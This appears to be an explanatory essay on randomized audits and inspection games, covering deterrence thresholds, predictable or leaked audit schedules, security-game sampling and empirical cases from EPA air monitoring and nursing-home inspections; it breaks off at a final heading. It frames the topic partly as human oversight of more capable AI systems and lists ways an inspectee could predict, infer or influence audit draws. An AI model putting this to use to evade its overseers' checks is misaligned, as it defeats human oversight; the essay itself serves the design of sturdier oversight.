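# Randomized audits when the inspectee may predict the inspector's random choices

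## Why random inspection deters, and what the inspectee must not know

A random audit is a check whose time or place an inspector picks by chance. Tax offices, transport companies, customs services and arms-control bodies use random audits because they cannot examine everything, and a party that does not know where the next check will be must allow for one anywhere. Game theorists model this as an inspection game between an inspector, who checks compliance with agreed rules, and an inspectee, who may gain by breaking them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications in arms control, accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

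Random audits deter only if the inspectee cannot predict them. An inspectee who could work out the inspector's choices in advance would break the rules only where no check was coming. The problem is worst when the inspectee is more capable than the inspector. It arises for possible agreements between humans and more capable AI systems, because humans could check only a sample of what such systems do. Random audits would help only if the systems could not use their greater ability to find out, or change, where the audits fall.

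### The deterrence threshold

Suppose the inspectee gets 0 for complying, gains g from a violation that the inspector misses, and loses b from one that the inspector detects. Assume that an audit always detects a violation it covers, and that the inspector can impose the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the same payoffs for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty and may be tempted to cheat.

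If the inspector audits with probability p, the inspectee's average gain from a violation is (1 − p)g − pb. This equals zero when p = g/(g + b). We call this value the deterrence threshold t, the lowest audit probability at which the inspectee no longer gains on average from a violation. With g = 1 and b = 4, t = 0.2. The average gain is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 at an audit probability of 0.1, and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 at 0.3.

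The threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to penalty. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, mention that China's export-control authority fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If one treats the turnover as the gain, the threshold is 20% for the smallest fine and 10% for the largest. (A fine of five times the gain leaves the offender with a net loss of four times the gain, as in the example above.) When the gain is much larger than any available penalty, the threshold approaches 1. With g = 96 and b = 4, the inspector would have to audit 96% of the time, so randomizing would save very little work. The required rate also rises if audits miss some violations. If audits detect only 80% of the violations they land on, the inspector needs to audit with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2.

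### When both sides choose at once

The threshold is only part of the game, since audits also reduce the inspector's payoff. Suppose an audit reduces it by 1, a missed violation by 12, and a detected violation by 2 in addition to the 1 for the audit. A detected violation is still a loss because the regime was meant to prevent it. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff first and the inspectee's second.

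| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| Inspector does not audit | 0, 0 | −12, 1 |

If the inspectee always complies, the inspector saves money by not auditing. But if the inspector never audits, the inspectee does better to violate. The inspector then does better to audit, and the inspectee goes back to complying. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives this cycle as the reason an inspection game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. The game does have a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, if both sides use mixed strategies. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses between actions at random with set probabilities.

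In the example, the inspector audits with probability 0.2, which leaves the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating. The inspectee violates with probability 0.1, which leaves the inspector indifferent between auditing and not auditing, because its expected loss is 1.2 whether it audits (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) or not (0.1 × 12). Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. A harsher penalty therefore lets the inspector audit less but does not change the rate of violations, which depends on the inspector's losses from audits and violations.

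Avenhaus analyses ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. If the fare is f, the fine b and the cost of checking one passenger e, the company should check a share f/b of passengers, and in equilibrium a share e/b of passengers will travel without paying. Fines then exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's checking rate came close to f/b, yet the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus's first explanation is that the checks were not purely random in practice, because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. He also blames the inspectors for taking too little account of how passengers differ in when and how often they travel.

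### Inspector leadership

An equilibrium in which the inspectee breaks the rules one time in ten is a poor result for a treaty. The inspector can do better by moving first. Under inspector leadership, the inspector publicly commits to an audit probability before the inspectee chooses how to act. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, justified this order of play by arguing that an inspector can openly say how often it will inspect, but an inspectee who has promised to comply cannot openly threaten to break that promise.

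Announcing the audit probability changes the outcome even if the probability stays the same. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves that the best probability to announce is the one from the simultaneous game, here 0.2, and that the inspectee responds by complying. The inspectee still gets 0 on average, but the inspector's average loss falls from 1.2 to 0.2, which is the cost of the audits alone.

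An indifferent inspectee can be assumed to comply because the inspector could always announce a slightly higher audit probability. At 0.21, a violation loses 0.05 on average, so very little extra auditing makes compliance strictly better. Das et al. instead assume that inspectees settle every tie in the way that is worst for the inspector, and show that some audit games then have no exactly optimal policy, only policies that come ever closer to optimal. Under either assumption, a practical inspector should audit slightly above the threshold.

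Committing to the audits is harder. Once the inspectee complies, every audit finds nothing, and an inspector free to change its mind would stop paying for them. The inspectee would foresee this. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector use a "roulette wheel" or another device that triggers an audit with a probability the inspectee can verify, and he suggests a treaty could fix the overall frequency of audits with a public randomisation device.

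These ideas came out of Cold War arms control. In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector with a fixed number of checks to spread over a longer series of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Maschler added the announcement and payoffs under which a detected violation hurts both sides. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), research after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty turned to accounting for nuclear material, and therefore to measurement error. From 1985, new problems came from treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and from the perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea.

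Inspector leadership still induces compliance in more realistic models. If audits can raise false alarms, steady compliance is no longer an equilibrium of the simultaneous game that Avenhaus analyses, but a credible announcement restores it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee also complies when inspections with false alarms take place over time.

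### An inspectee who can count

In Dresher's game, the inspectee can already learn about coming audits without any special ability. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis recast the game as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. They make explicit the assumption that the smuggler knows how many inspections there will be and learns of each one as it happens.

Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over three periods and the inspectee wants to violate once, with g = 1 and b = 4. If the inspectee could not see the inspection, the inspector could place it in each period with probability 1/3. That is well above the threshold of 0.2, so a violation would lose 2/3 on average. An inspectee who can see the inspection will wait until it has taken place and then violate in a remaining period without risk.

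Von Stengel's general solution gives the inspector's best reply. With n periods and m inspections left, the inspector should inspect now with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) is the sum, for i from 0 to m, of C(n, i) × b^(m − i), and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. Here b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain, which is again 4. The probability of inspecting is 1/7 in the first period, 1/6 in the second if the inspection is still unused, and 1 in the third if it is unused then. The overall probabilities that the inspection falls in the first, second and third periods are therefore 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. The inspectee can still expect 2/7, either by violating at once, which yields 6/7 − 4/7, or by waiting, which succeeds with probability 2/7, when the inspection comes in one of the first two periods.

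Independent draws close this gap. If the inspector decides afresh in each period whether to inspect, with a probability just above 0.2, the inspectee can't learn anything about future inspections by watching past ones. The inspector makes about 0.6 inspections on average, fewer than before, though it must be ready to make three. A fixed quota is convenient for planning, but it lets an inspectee who keeps count partly predict the remaining inspections.

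### Auditing a sample of many units

Most regimes cover many places or records at once. Suppose the inspectee has N units, k of them contain violations, and the inspector audits v units with every set of v equally likely. The first audit misses all the violations with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, the second misses with probability (N − 1 − k)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that at least one audit hits a violation is therefore

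1 − ∏ (N − i − k)/(N − i), with i running from 0 to v − 1.

If k = 10 of N = 1,000 items are violations, 205 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one, and 368 give a 99% chance. If there is only one violation, v audits find it with probability v/N, so 205 audits would find it only 20.5% of the time.

Deterrence and near-certain detection require different numbers of audits. With g = 1 and b = 4, 200 audits are enough to deter one violation among 1,000 units. Suppose instead that ten violations bring ten times the gain, while the penalty stays at 4 and the discovery of any one violation wipes out the whole profit. The detection probability needed for deterrence rises to 10/14, or about 0.71, but 118 audits are enough to reach it because they are much more likely to find at least one of ten violations than a single violation. On these payoffs, the single violation is the hardest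 to deter, so enough audits to deter it will also deter the larger schemes.

### What may be public and what must stay secret

The payoffs, the number of units, the number of audits and the audit probability of 0.2 for each unit can all be public. Leadership requires the inspector to publish the probability, since an announcement can deter only those who hear it. The audit draw, which is the actual selection of times or places, must stay unknown to the inspectee, but only until the inspectee can no longer change the conduct under audit. This is why the timing of the draw matters.

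An inspectee who knows which 200 of 1,000 units will be audited faces a certain audit at those 200 and no risk at the other 800, instead of a probability of 0.2 at each. It can comply at the 200, violate at the 800 and collect the full gain on each violation, and the inspector will find nothing wrong. Deterrence therefore requires that, for every unit, the probability of an audit given everything the inspectee knows be at least t. A long-run audit frequency above t is not enough.

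Cryptographers use min-entropy to measure how hard a random choice is to guess. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best single guess is right. Suppose an inspector picks one of 1,024 sites. If all are equally likely, the best guess succeeds once in 1,024 times and the min-entropy is 10 bits. If the inspector picks one site half the time, the min-entropy is 1 bit, however evenly the inspector spreads the other half over the remaining 1,023. Averaging unpredictability over all outcomes would obscure this weakness, which a predictor would exploit.

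Min-entropy does not translate directly into deterrence, because the inspectee needs only to find one site that the inspector will not visit, not to guess the one that the inspector will. With a single audit among 1,024 sites, almost any site will do. Min-entropy measures the quality of the random source, while the threshold determines how much auditing that source must direct. The inspector needs a good enough source and enough audits, and how much deterrence a partly predictable draw loses depends on how the two combine.

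An inspectee can defeat the secrecy of the draw by three routes:

- It can reconstruct the draw, by calculating the selection from the method that produced it and from earlier selections.
- It can infer the draw from the inspector's conduct, as Munich's fare-dodgers did when they recognised the inspectors.
- It can influence the draw, by acting on the source of randomness so that the audits fall where they do no harm.

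Some random schedules are easier to predict than others. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, Diamond (1982) looked for the timetable that finds a violation soonest when the inspectee cannot see the inspections. Diamond found that the best policies pick at random from a family of timetables that differ in a single parameter. One random number therefore fixes every date, so an inspectee who learned the date of one visit could in general work out the rest.

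Dresher noted in 1962 that an inspectee may also alter the population from which the inspector samples. Even a perfectly secret draw cannot select a site that is missing from the list.

An inspectee can be "more capable" in several ways, and each threatens the draw differently. Greater computing power and better algorithms help with reconstruction, but only if the inspectee has information to compute from. A draw has computational unpredictability if it follows in principle from information the inspectee holds and only the length of the calculation protects it. A faster machine or a new method may end that protection. If the inspectee lacks the necessary information, the draw has unconditional unpredictability, and no amount of computation reveals it. Better observation helps with inference and can also supply the missing information, for example by exposing the number a computer used to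 generate the schedule. Power to act on the world helps with influence, because an inspectee that can reach the device, the network or the staff behind the draw does not have to predict anything.

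## How much deterrence is lost when the draw is partly predictable

An inspectee rarely learns the whole audit draw, and more often picks up hints about which days or sites are more likely to be audited. An inspector who audits one day in five will not deter a violation on a day when the inspectee knows the chance is one in forty. The inspectee will choose the occasion it judges safest, so the probability of an audit has to reach the deterrence threshold even then.

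### A forecast that is usually right

Suppose the inspectee forecasts "audit" or "no audit" before each occasion, and the forecast is right with probability a whether or not an audit is coming. At a = 0.5 the forecast is worth no more than a coin toss, and at a = 1 it is perfect. If the inspector audits with probability p, an audit follows a mistaken "no audit" forecast with probability p(1 − a), and a correct "no audit" forecast occurs with probability (1 − p)a. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an audit after "no audit" is

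p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a).

With p = 0.2 and a = 0.9, this is 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7%. If the gain is 1 and the penalty 4, as in the earlier example, the inspectee gains 0.86 on average from a violation after this forecast, nearly the full gain of 1.

The inspector can restore deterrence by auditing more, until the chance of an audit after "no audit" is back at the deterrence threshold t. Setting the expression equal to t and solving for p gives

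p = ta / (ta + (1 − t)(1 − a)).

The table applies this to t = 0.2. Its last column gives the inspectee's average gain per occasion if the inspector stays at 20% and the inspectee violates only after "no audit".

| Forecast accuracy a | Audit rate needed to deter | Inspectee's gain if the rate stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 0.64 |
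| 0.99 | 96% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.80 |

If the inspector audits exactly at the threshold, any forecast accuracy above 50% makes some violations worthwhile. A forecast that is right 70% of the time nearly doubles the auditing required, and with one that is right 99% of the time, the inspector has to audit almost everything.

The required odds of an audit are t/(1 − t) multiplied by a/(1 − a), so a forecast that is right 90% of the time raises the required odds ninefold. The inspector could instead keep auditing at 20% and raise the penalty by the same factor, from 4 times the gain to 36 times. Neither remedy works if the inspectee predicts audits perfectly, because it can then always avoid the penalty, however large it is. The inspector must then audit every occasion or reduce the gain from a violation, if necessary to zero.

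Average accuracy can also understate the danger, because deterrence depends on how far the inspectee can trust its most confident prediction that no audit is coming. For example, an inspectee might be able to rule out an audit on one unaudited day in ten, perhaps because it knows that every inspector is abroad, and learn nothing on other days. At an audit rate of 20%, it has useful information on only 8% of days. But on those days it is certain that it won't be audited, so no audit rate below 100% will deter it.

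The inspector usually has to set its audit rate without knowing how accurate the inspectee's forecasts are. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) treats this as a separate case in network security, between an attacker who learns the defences exactly and one who learns nothing. This attacker holds a probabilistic belief about the defences, and the defender does not know what that belief is. Underestimating the forecasts' accuracy can leave violations profitable. If the inspector assumes an accuracy of 0.7 and audits at 37%, but the true accuracy is 0.9, the chance of an audit after a forecast of "no audit" is only about 6%, and a violation then gains the inspectee about 0.70 on average.

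Partial prediction has a similar effect in a wider class of games. *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (Athanasakos and Perlaza, 2024) covers games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. One player announces its probabilities and then draws an action, which the other player observes through noise. They prove that the observer's equilibrium payoff lies between what it would get with no observation and with perfect observation. In one of their examples these limits are about 0.2 and 2, and the payoff rises towards 2 as the noise shrinks. In another, the first player's best strategy is a single fixed action, so the observer gains nothing by watching. The same is true when an inspector audits everything, because there is no random choice to predict.

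### Waiting for the safest occasion

An inspectee with many chances to violate can ignore doubtful forecasts and wait for a more certain one, which an inspectee with only one chance cannot do. Suppose it has three independent clues about each day's audit, each right 70% of the time. All three point to "no audit" on about 28% of days, and on those days the chance of an audit falls from 20% to 2%. To deter violations even on those days, the inspector would have to audit on 76% of all days, about twice the rate needed against a single clue. With ten such clues, the inspectee would have to wait about 44 days on average for all of them to point to "no audit", but it could then be almost certain that no audit was coming.

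Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, calculated how much a player gains by choosing when to play. Two players prepare moves in matching pennies, a game that one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. Each then gets a signal about the other's preparations. Suppose each signal is right two times in three. If either player can call off a round, each wins half of the rounds played. A player who can force a round whenever its signal looks good wins two thirds of the rounds played. If it can also withdraw whenever the opponent is willing to play, it wins four fifths. In most inspection regimes, the inspectee has a similar freedom because it can choose when to violate.

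Frequent checks can even help an inspectee who is learning the timetable. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment in which fish vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other regime.

Waiting helps less if the opportunity may disappear or the violation takes a long time. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) analyses an attack that takes time t at a location patrollers pass at an average rate λ. If they pass at equal intervals and λt = 3.2, an attack will meet three or four patrollers whenever it begins. The value of this game is the same whether or not the attacker can see the patrollers. A predictable timetable does no harm here because no gap is long enough for the violation. For audits, the equivalent is a violation that continues, or leaves evidence, for longer than the interval between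 checks.

Where the gaps are long enough to exploit, randomness matters again, but a moving inspector has to travel more to achieve it. In *Patrol Security Game* (2024), the attacker chooses the time, place and duration of the attack. A more random schedule can help if the attacker can see the patroller and the penalty is large compared with what the sites are worth. But the most efficient tours have little randomness, so the defender has to balance efficiency against unpredictability. *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (2020) covers two measures of a patrol's unpredictability: the entropy rate, for the sequence of places visited, and the return-time entropy, for the intervals between visits to the same place. An inspectee at a fixed site cares mostly about the intervals.

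### Making the forecast worse

The inspector can try to make the inspectee's forecasts less accurate instead of auditing more. Kuhle's model includes decoys, fake signals that replace the true one with some probability. If the inspectee's forecast is right 90% of the time and misleading decoys replace 20% of its signals, the accuracy falls to 72% and the audit rate needed to deter falls from 69% to 39%. If decoys replace four signals in nine, the forecast is no better than a coin toss. An inspector who can replace more than that has to make some of the decoys accurate, because an inspectee that knew most of its signals were false would believe the opposite.

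These figures assume that the inspectee cannot tell a decoy from a genuine signal, which is questionable if the inspectee observes better than the inspector does. An inspectee that recognised every decoy could ignore the decoys, wait for a genuine signal and act on it with the full 90% accuracy.

The inspector can also vary its procedure at random, so that the same outward sign does not always mean the same thing. How much this helps depends on whether the inspectee can see which procedure is in use. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of publishing either a secret bit or its opposite, depending on a fair coin. An observer learns the secret if they see the coin and nothing about it otherwise. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the defender hides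 its choice between two procedures, the attacker learns at most the average of what each would reveal alone. In a standard game, by contrast, the payoff from mixing two actions equals the average of their separate payoffs.

### A leak from one target to the others

An inspectee may also watch other sites to predict whether the one where it might violate will be audited. Game theorists have studied this in security games, in which a defender guards a random subset of targets and an attacker then strikes one. A guarded target corresponds to an audited site. In most of these models, including those behind randomized security schedules at Los Angeles International Airport, the attacker knows the probabilities but cannot see any of the actual draw.

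*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption and lets the attacker learn whether one target is guarded. In its example, a defender has two guards for four targets. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if a guard is there and loses 2 if not. If the attacker strikes target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 if a guard is there and loses 1 if not. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. Without a leak, the defender should guard targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. The average payoff is then 0 for both players, whichever target is attacked.

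Many draws produce these rates. The table shows the defender's average payoff, with and without a leak, for two of them and for a third draw that changes the rates. The results for a watched target 2 follow from the same payoffs.

| How the defender draws the pair to guard | No leak | Attacker watches target 1 | Attacker watches target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 with probability 2/3; 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
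| 1 and 2 with probability 10/27; 3 and 4 with probability 1/27; each other pair with probability 4/27 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| 1 always, with 2 (probability 5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.44 |

With the first draw, an attacker who sees target 1 learns the whole plan. If a guard is there, targets 3 and 4 are empty and the attacker strikes one of them. If not, the attacker strikes target 1. The second draw uses all six pairs of targets. If the attacker sees a guard at target 1, there is a 5/9 chance of a guard at target 2 and a 2/9 chance at each of the others, so the attacker has no target that is certain to be unguarded. But if target 1 is empty, the attacker can still see that and strike it.

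The third draw is the best possible if the attacker is watching target 1, because the defender always guards that target and watching it reveals nothing. But protection is weaker elsewhere, and if the attacker is watching target 2, the defender does worse than with either of the other draws.

Finding the best draw is hard even in this simple setting. Without leaks, the defender needs only one probability for each target, but with leaks it also has to consider the probability of guarding each pair of targets together, since this determines what an attacker who learns whether one is guarded can infer about the other. Xu and colleagues show that the core of the resulting calculation is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The calculation becomes manageable if only a few known targets can leak.

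### The curse of correlation

*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2017) extends the problem to patrols that move over time. In one example, two rangers protect four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. One schedule chooses at random among three complete patrol plans, which gives every area its intended probability of a visit at each time.

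A poacher watches the top-left area in the morning. If rangers are there, they must be following the third plan, which leaves two particular areas empty in the afternoon. If not, they must be following the first or second plan, both of which leave the bottom-left area empty in the afternoon. Either way, the poacher can find a safe area without knowing the probability of each plan, just by knowing how the morning and afternoon patrols are related.

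The authors call this effect the curse of correlation. They prove that if the defender always uses all its patrols, watching any target whose status is uncertain reduces, on average, the total uncertainty about the others, because a patrol cannot be in two places at once.

Seeing one audit can reveal very little about the others. If an inspector audits 200 of 1,000 units and every set of 200 is equally likely, an inspectee that sees an audit at one unit learns that the probability at each of the others is 199/999, or 19.92% instead of 20%. Suppose the inspector instead prepares five lists of 200 units, with no unit on two lists, and picks one list at random. Each unit still has a 20% chance of an audit, but an inspectee that knows the lists and sees one audit can tell which 800 units will not be audited. Drawing independently for each unit would remove the correlation between audits, but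 the number of audits would then vary, typically by about 13 either side of 200, and an inspector with a fixed staff might not be able to handle that.

Schedules with few plans are common because they are easy to compute. One standard method, comb sampling, treats each guard as a bucket of height 1 and fills the buckets in order with blocks as tall as the targets' guarding probabilities. If a block does not fit, the rest of it goes into the next bucket. A horizontal line at a random height then picks out the targets to guard. In the four-target example, the line can produce only three pairs: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. The method never uses more than one plan beyond the number of targets, so each plan has a large share of the probability, and one observation can rule out most of the other plans.

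Maximum-entropy sampling chooses the draw with the highest Shannon entropy, the average unpredictability of the outcome, among all draws that produce the required rates. When the defender can guard any set of k targets, each target has a weight, and the probability of a plan is proportional to the product of its targets' weights. An algorithm finds the weights that produce the required rates, then goes through the targets one at a time and adds each to the plan with a calculated probability until the plan has k targets. The defender never has to list all the possible plans, even if there are astronomically many.

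In the four-target example, this method gives −0.91 whether the attacker watches target 1 or target 2, which is close to the second draw in the table and much better than the first. A simpler alternative is to shuffle the targets before each round of comb sampling, which also spreads the draw over very many plans.

### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested these methods in 2015 on payoffs from Los Angeles airport checkpoints and in simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. With the best possible defence, the defender lost about half as much from a leak as with standard comb sampling in the simulated games, and about 65% as much with the airport payoffs. Maximum-entropy sampling and shuffled comb sampling performed almost as well as the best defence when any target might leak, but clearly worse than the tailored solution when only a few known targets could.

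In the 2018 experiments, the tailored solution did better than maximum-entropy sampling when the defender knew exactly which target was leaking, but worse when the defender had only a rough idea or had been deceived by the attacker into protecting a target that was not leaking. A capable inspectee may be able to deceive the inspector in this way, which is a good reason to prefer a draw that does not depend on guessing where the inspectee is looking.

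In simulated patrols of nine areas over nine periods, an attacker saw up to six of the areas in the first period and struck in the last. Maximum-entropy patrols performed almost as well as if the attacker had seen nothing, while the standard method did gradually worse as the attacker watched more areas. The advantage grew with the number of periods, because a patrol's first position predicts its later positions less and less well. In simulated air-marshal schedules with 100 flights, 100,000 maximum-entropy draws produced 99,997 different plans on average, while the standard method used 53.

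All of these results come from simulations with simple attackers who saw a few targets and struck once. Exact maximum-entropy sampling is also hard to compute for general patrols, as hard as counting problems with no known efficient solution. But Xu and colleagues found fast algorithms for small numbers of patrollers and for round-trip flights. They also offer a quicker approximation, which usually did slightly worse.

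### A few well-chosen questions

High Shannon entropy does not guarantee protection against an inspectee that obtains exactly the information it needs. Alon, Emek and colleagues study this worst case in *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, where the adversary knows the probabilities and can get true answers to b yes-or-no questions about the actual draw. An inspectee might get such answers from an insider or by combining many small observations.

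Suppose the inspector audits each of many sites independently with probability 0.2, and the inspectee can get the answer to one yes-or-no question about the draw. The inspectee can pick two sites and ask whether the first will be audited. It violates at the first if the answer is no and at the second if the answer is yes. The inspector then catches it only if both sites will be audited, which has probability 0.04. With two questions, the inspectee can choose among four sites and cut the probability to 0.0016. Alon and colleagues prove that if the inspector succeeds with probability q when nothing leaks, b answers reduce this to at most q raised to the power 2^b, whatever draw the inspector uses. To keep a 20% chance of catching a violation in this example, the inspector would have to audit 45% of sites if the inspectee has one question, 67% if it has two and 82% if it has three.

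Drawing from more plans adds little protection against such questions. If the inspector would catch a violation 20% of the time without a leak, the same result implies that the inspectee can always find a safe site with two answers when there are 53 plans, and with three when there are 100,000. Maximum-entropy sampling protects well against an inspectee that happens to see some of the audits, but hardly at all against one that can ask anything about the draw.

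The inspector is better off if the inspectee must choose its questions first, because the inspector can then design the draw around them, as the defender did by always guarding target 1. In some of these games, a limited number of answers has almost no effect. Similarly, *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) shows that if some of a player's random bits leak in a repeated game, a player who doesn't know which ones leaked can still do as well as if it knew and discarded them.

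High audit coverage still deters an inspectee that learns a few yes-or-no answers about the draw, but deterrence falls quickly after that. If the inspector leaves one random site in 100 unaudited, an inspectee that guesses has a 1% chance of finding it. Three answers raise this chance to 8%, and seven are enough to identify the site.

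## What inspectees do when they know the schedule

An inspectee may not need to forecast audits, because many inspectors publish their dates or come at regular intervals. How inspectees exploit this is usually hard to measure, because most regulators observe conduct only during inspections. Two sources that also cover the time between inspections are satellite data on US air pollution and payroll records from US nursing homes.

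### Air monitoring one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces national limits on particles in outdoor air. Staff usually collect filters by hand and analyse them in a laboratory, so the agency lets many monitoring sites sample only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. All these sites follow the same calendar, which the EPA publishes before the year begins. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects, so local governments as well as polluters want low readings.

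*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used NASA satellite data to compare particle levels on the monitored day with levels on the other five days. The satellite measured particles around each site at about 10:30 every morning, in squares 10 km across. The data cover 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle levels were about the same on all five unmonitored days and 1.6% lower on the monitored day, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

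Comparing inspected days with uninspected ones is usually misleading, because inspectors often come when something has already gone wrong. Here the calendar sets the monitoring days in advance, regardless of pollution levels. Because the cycle is six days long, monitoring falls on each day of the week once every 42 days. There is no reason for traffic, factory shifts or weather to follow such a cycle, and the pollution gap stayed the same when Zou controlled for weather, season, day of the week and site.

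Zou also looked for a gap where nobody had a reason to exploit the calendar. There was none around sites that took samples every day, or around more than 800 sites for hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the six-day calendar but had no legal limits to meet. The most persuasive test used 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, even though the calendar continued and Zou knew which days would have been monitoring days. Closing the sites removed the reason to hold back on those days but left the local industry and climate in place.

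After the closures, pollution at the closed sites rose on the former monitoring days and changed little on other days, compared with sites in the same state that stayed open. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to unmonitored days. Monitoring therefore reduced pollution, but mainly on the one day in six when the monitors were running.

The gap was much larger when a county risked exceeding the annual limit for fine particles, which was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It exceeded 7% if the county's average in the previous month had been above 15, and disappeared if levels had been far below that. If air at ground level were 7% dirtier on unmonitored days all year, the true average would be about 15.9 when the monitor recorded exactly 15.

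Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the cuts, because factories do not usually have the previous month's readings. Many local agencies issue warnings when air pollution is high, asking residents to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored day. But the monitoring schedule seems to have affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings probably explain only a small part of the gap. The satellite data cannot show who else cut emissions.

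At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Their calendar was just as public, but polluters would have had to hold back twice as often. More frequent checks may therefore make up for some predictability, although the comparison is not an experiment, because the EPA often uses the more frequent schedule in more polluted areas. Zou also found a significant response at one-day-in-three sites far from any daily monitor.

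### Nursing homes between inspections

Keeping the date secret does not help much if the inspectee knows when an inspection is unlikely. US nursing homes receive unannounced inspections, but state agencies must inspect each home at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A home could be almost certain that it would have no routine inspection for about the first 35 weeks after its last one. The time since the last inspection also predicted the next one well in the eight other inspection regimes they examined, including those for New York restaurants, mines and drug manufacturers.

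The authors measured each home's effort from daily payroll records and its use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It then fell and stayed low until the next inspection became likely. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation rise in effort was associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

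The survival rate that the authors predicted from patients' health before admission hardly varied over the cycle, which suggests that a change in the mix of patients did not produce the pattern. Effort also rose sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles. The authors concluded that most homes were responding to the general risk of an inspection and not to tip-offs about the date.

Effort rose quickly as the risk of inspection went from almost nothing to a modest level, and more slowly after that. A modest risk every week should therefore produce more effort than the same number of inspections concentrated in a few months. Gandhi and colleagues fitted a model to the data and used it to compare three kinds of timing. The table gives the lives saved each year compared with having no inspections. Its last column gives the share of the variation in homes' quality that the regulator knows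 about in an average week, at the current inspection frequency.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved, current frequency | Lives saved, 25% more inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 886 | 1,112 | 56.3% |
| Same probability every week | 978 | 1,225 | 54.8% |
| Fixed dates | 771 | 973 | 56.3% |

Making the timing unpredictable saves 92 more lives a year, about as many as 10% more inspections would. Extra inspections also save more lives when homes cannot predict them. Increasing inspections by 25% saves another 247 lives a year with unpredictable timing and 202 with fixed dates.

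These estimates come from a model, and no agency has tried the alternatives. The model also assumes that homes behave the same way in the weeks after an inspection, when inspectors may return, under every kind of timing. Fixed dates reduce the number of lives saved by only 13%, partly because changing staffing quickly is expensive, so homes start preparing before the inspection is due. Air polluters could wait until the monitoring day and pollute less for 24 hours. A known date helps an inspectee more if it can change its conduct quickly and cheaply.

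Preparation also affects what inspectors learn. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, conclude that inspection ratings are unlikely to reflect nursing homes' absolute quality, because homes respond strategically, but do predict which homes are better than others. That may be enough for a family choosing a home, but not for a regulator that needs to know whether a home meets a fixed standard.

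### The same audits, disclosed and private

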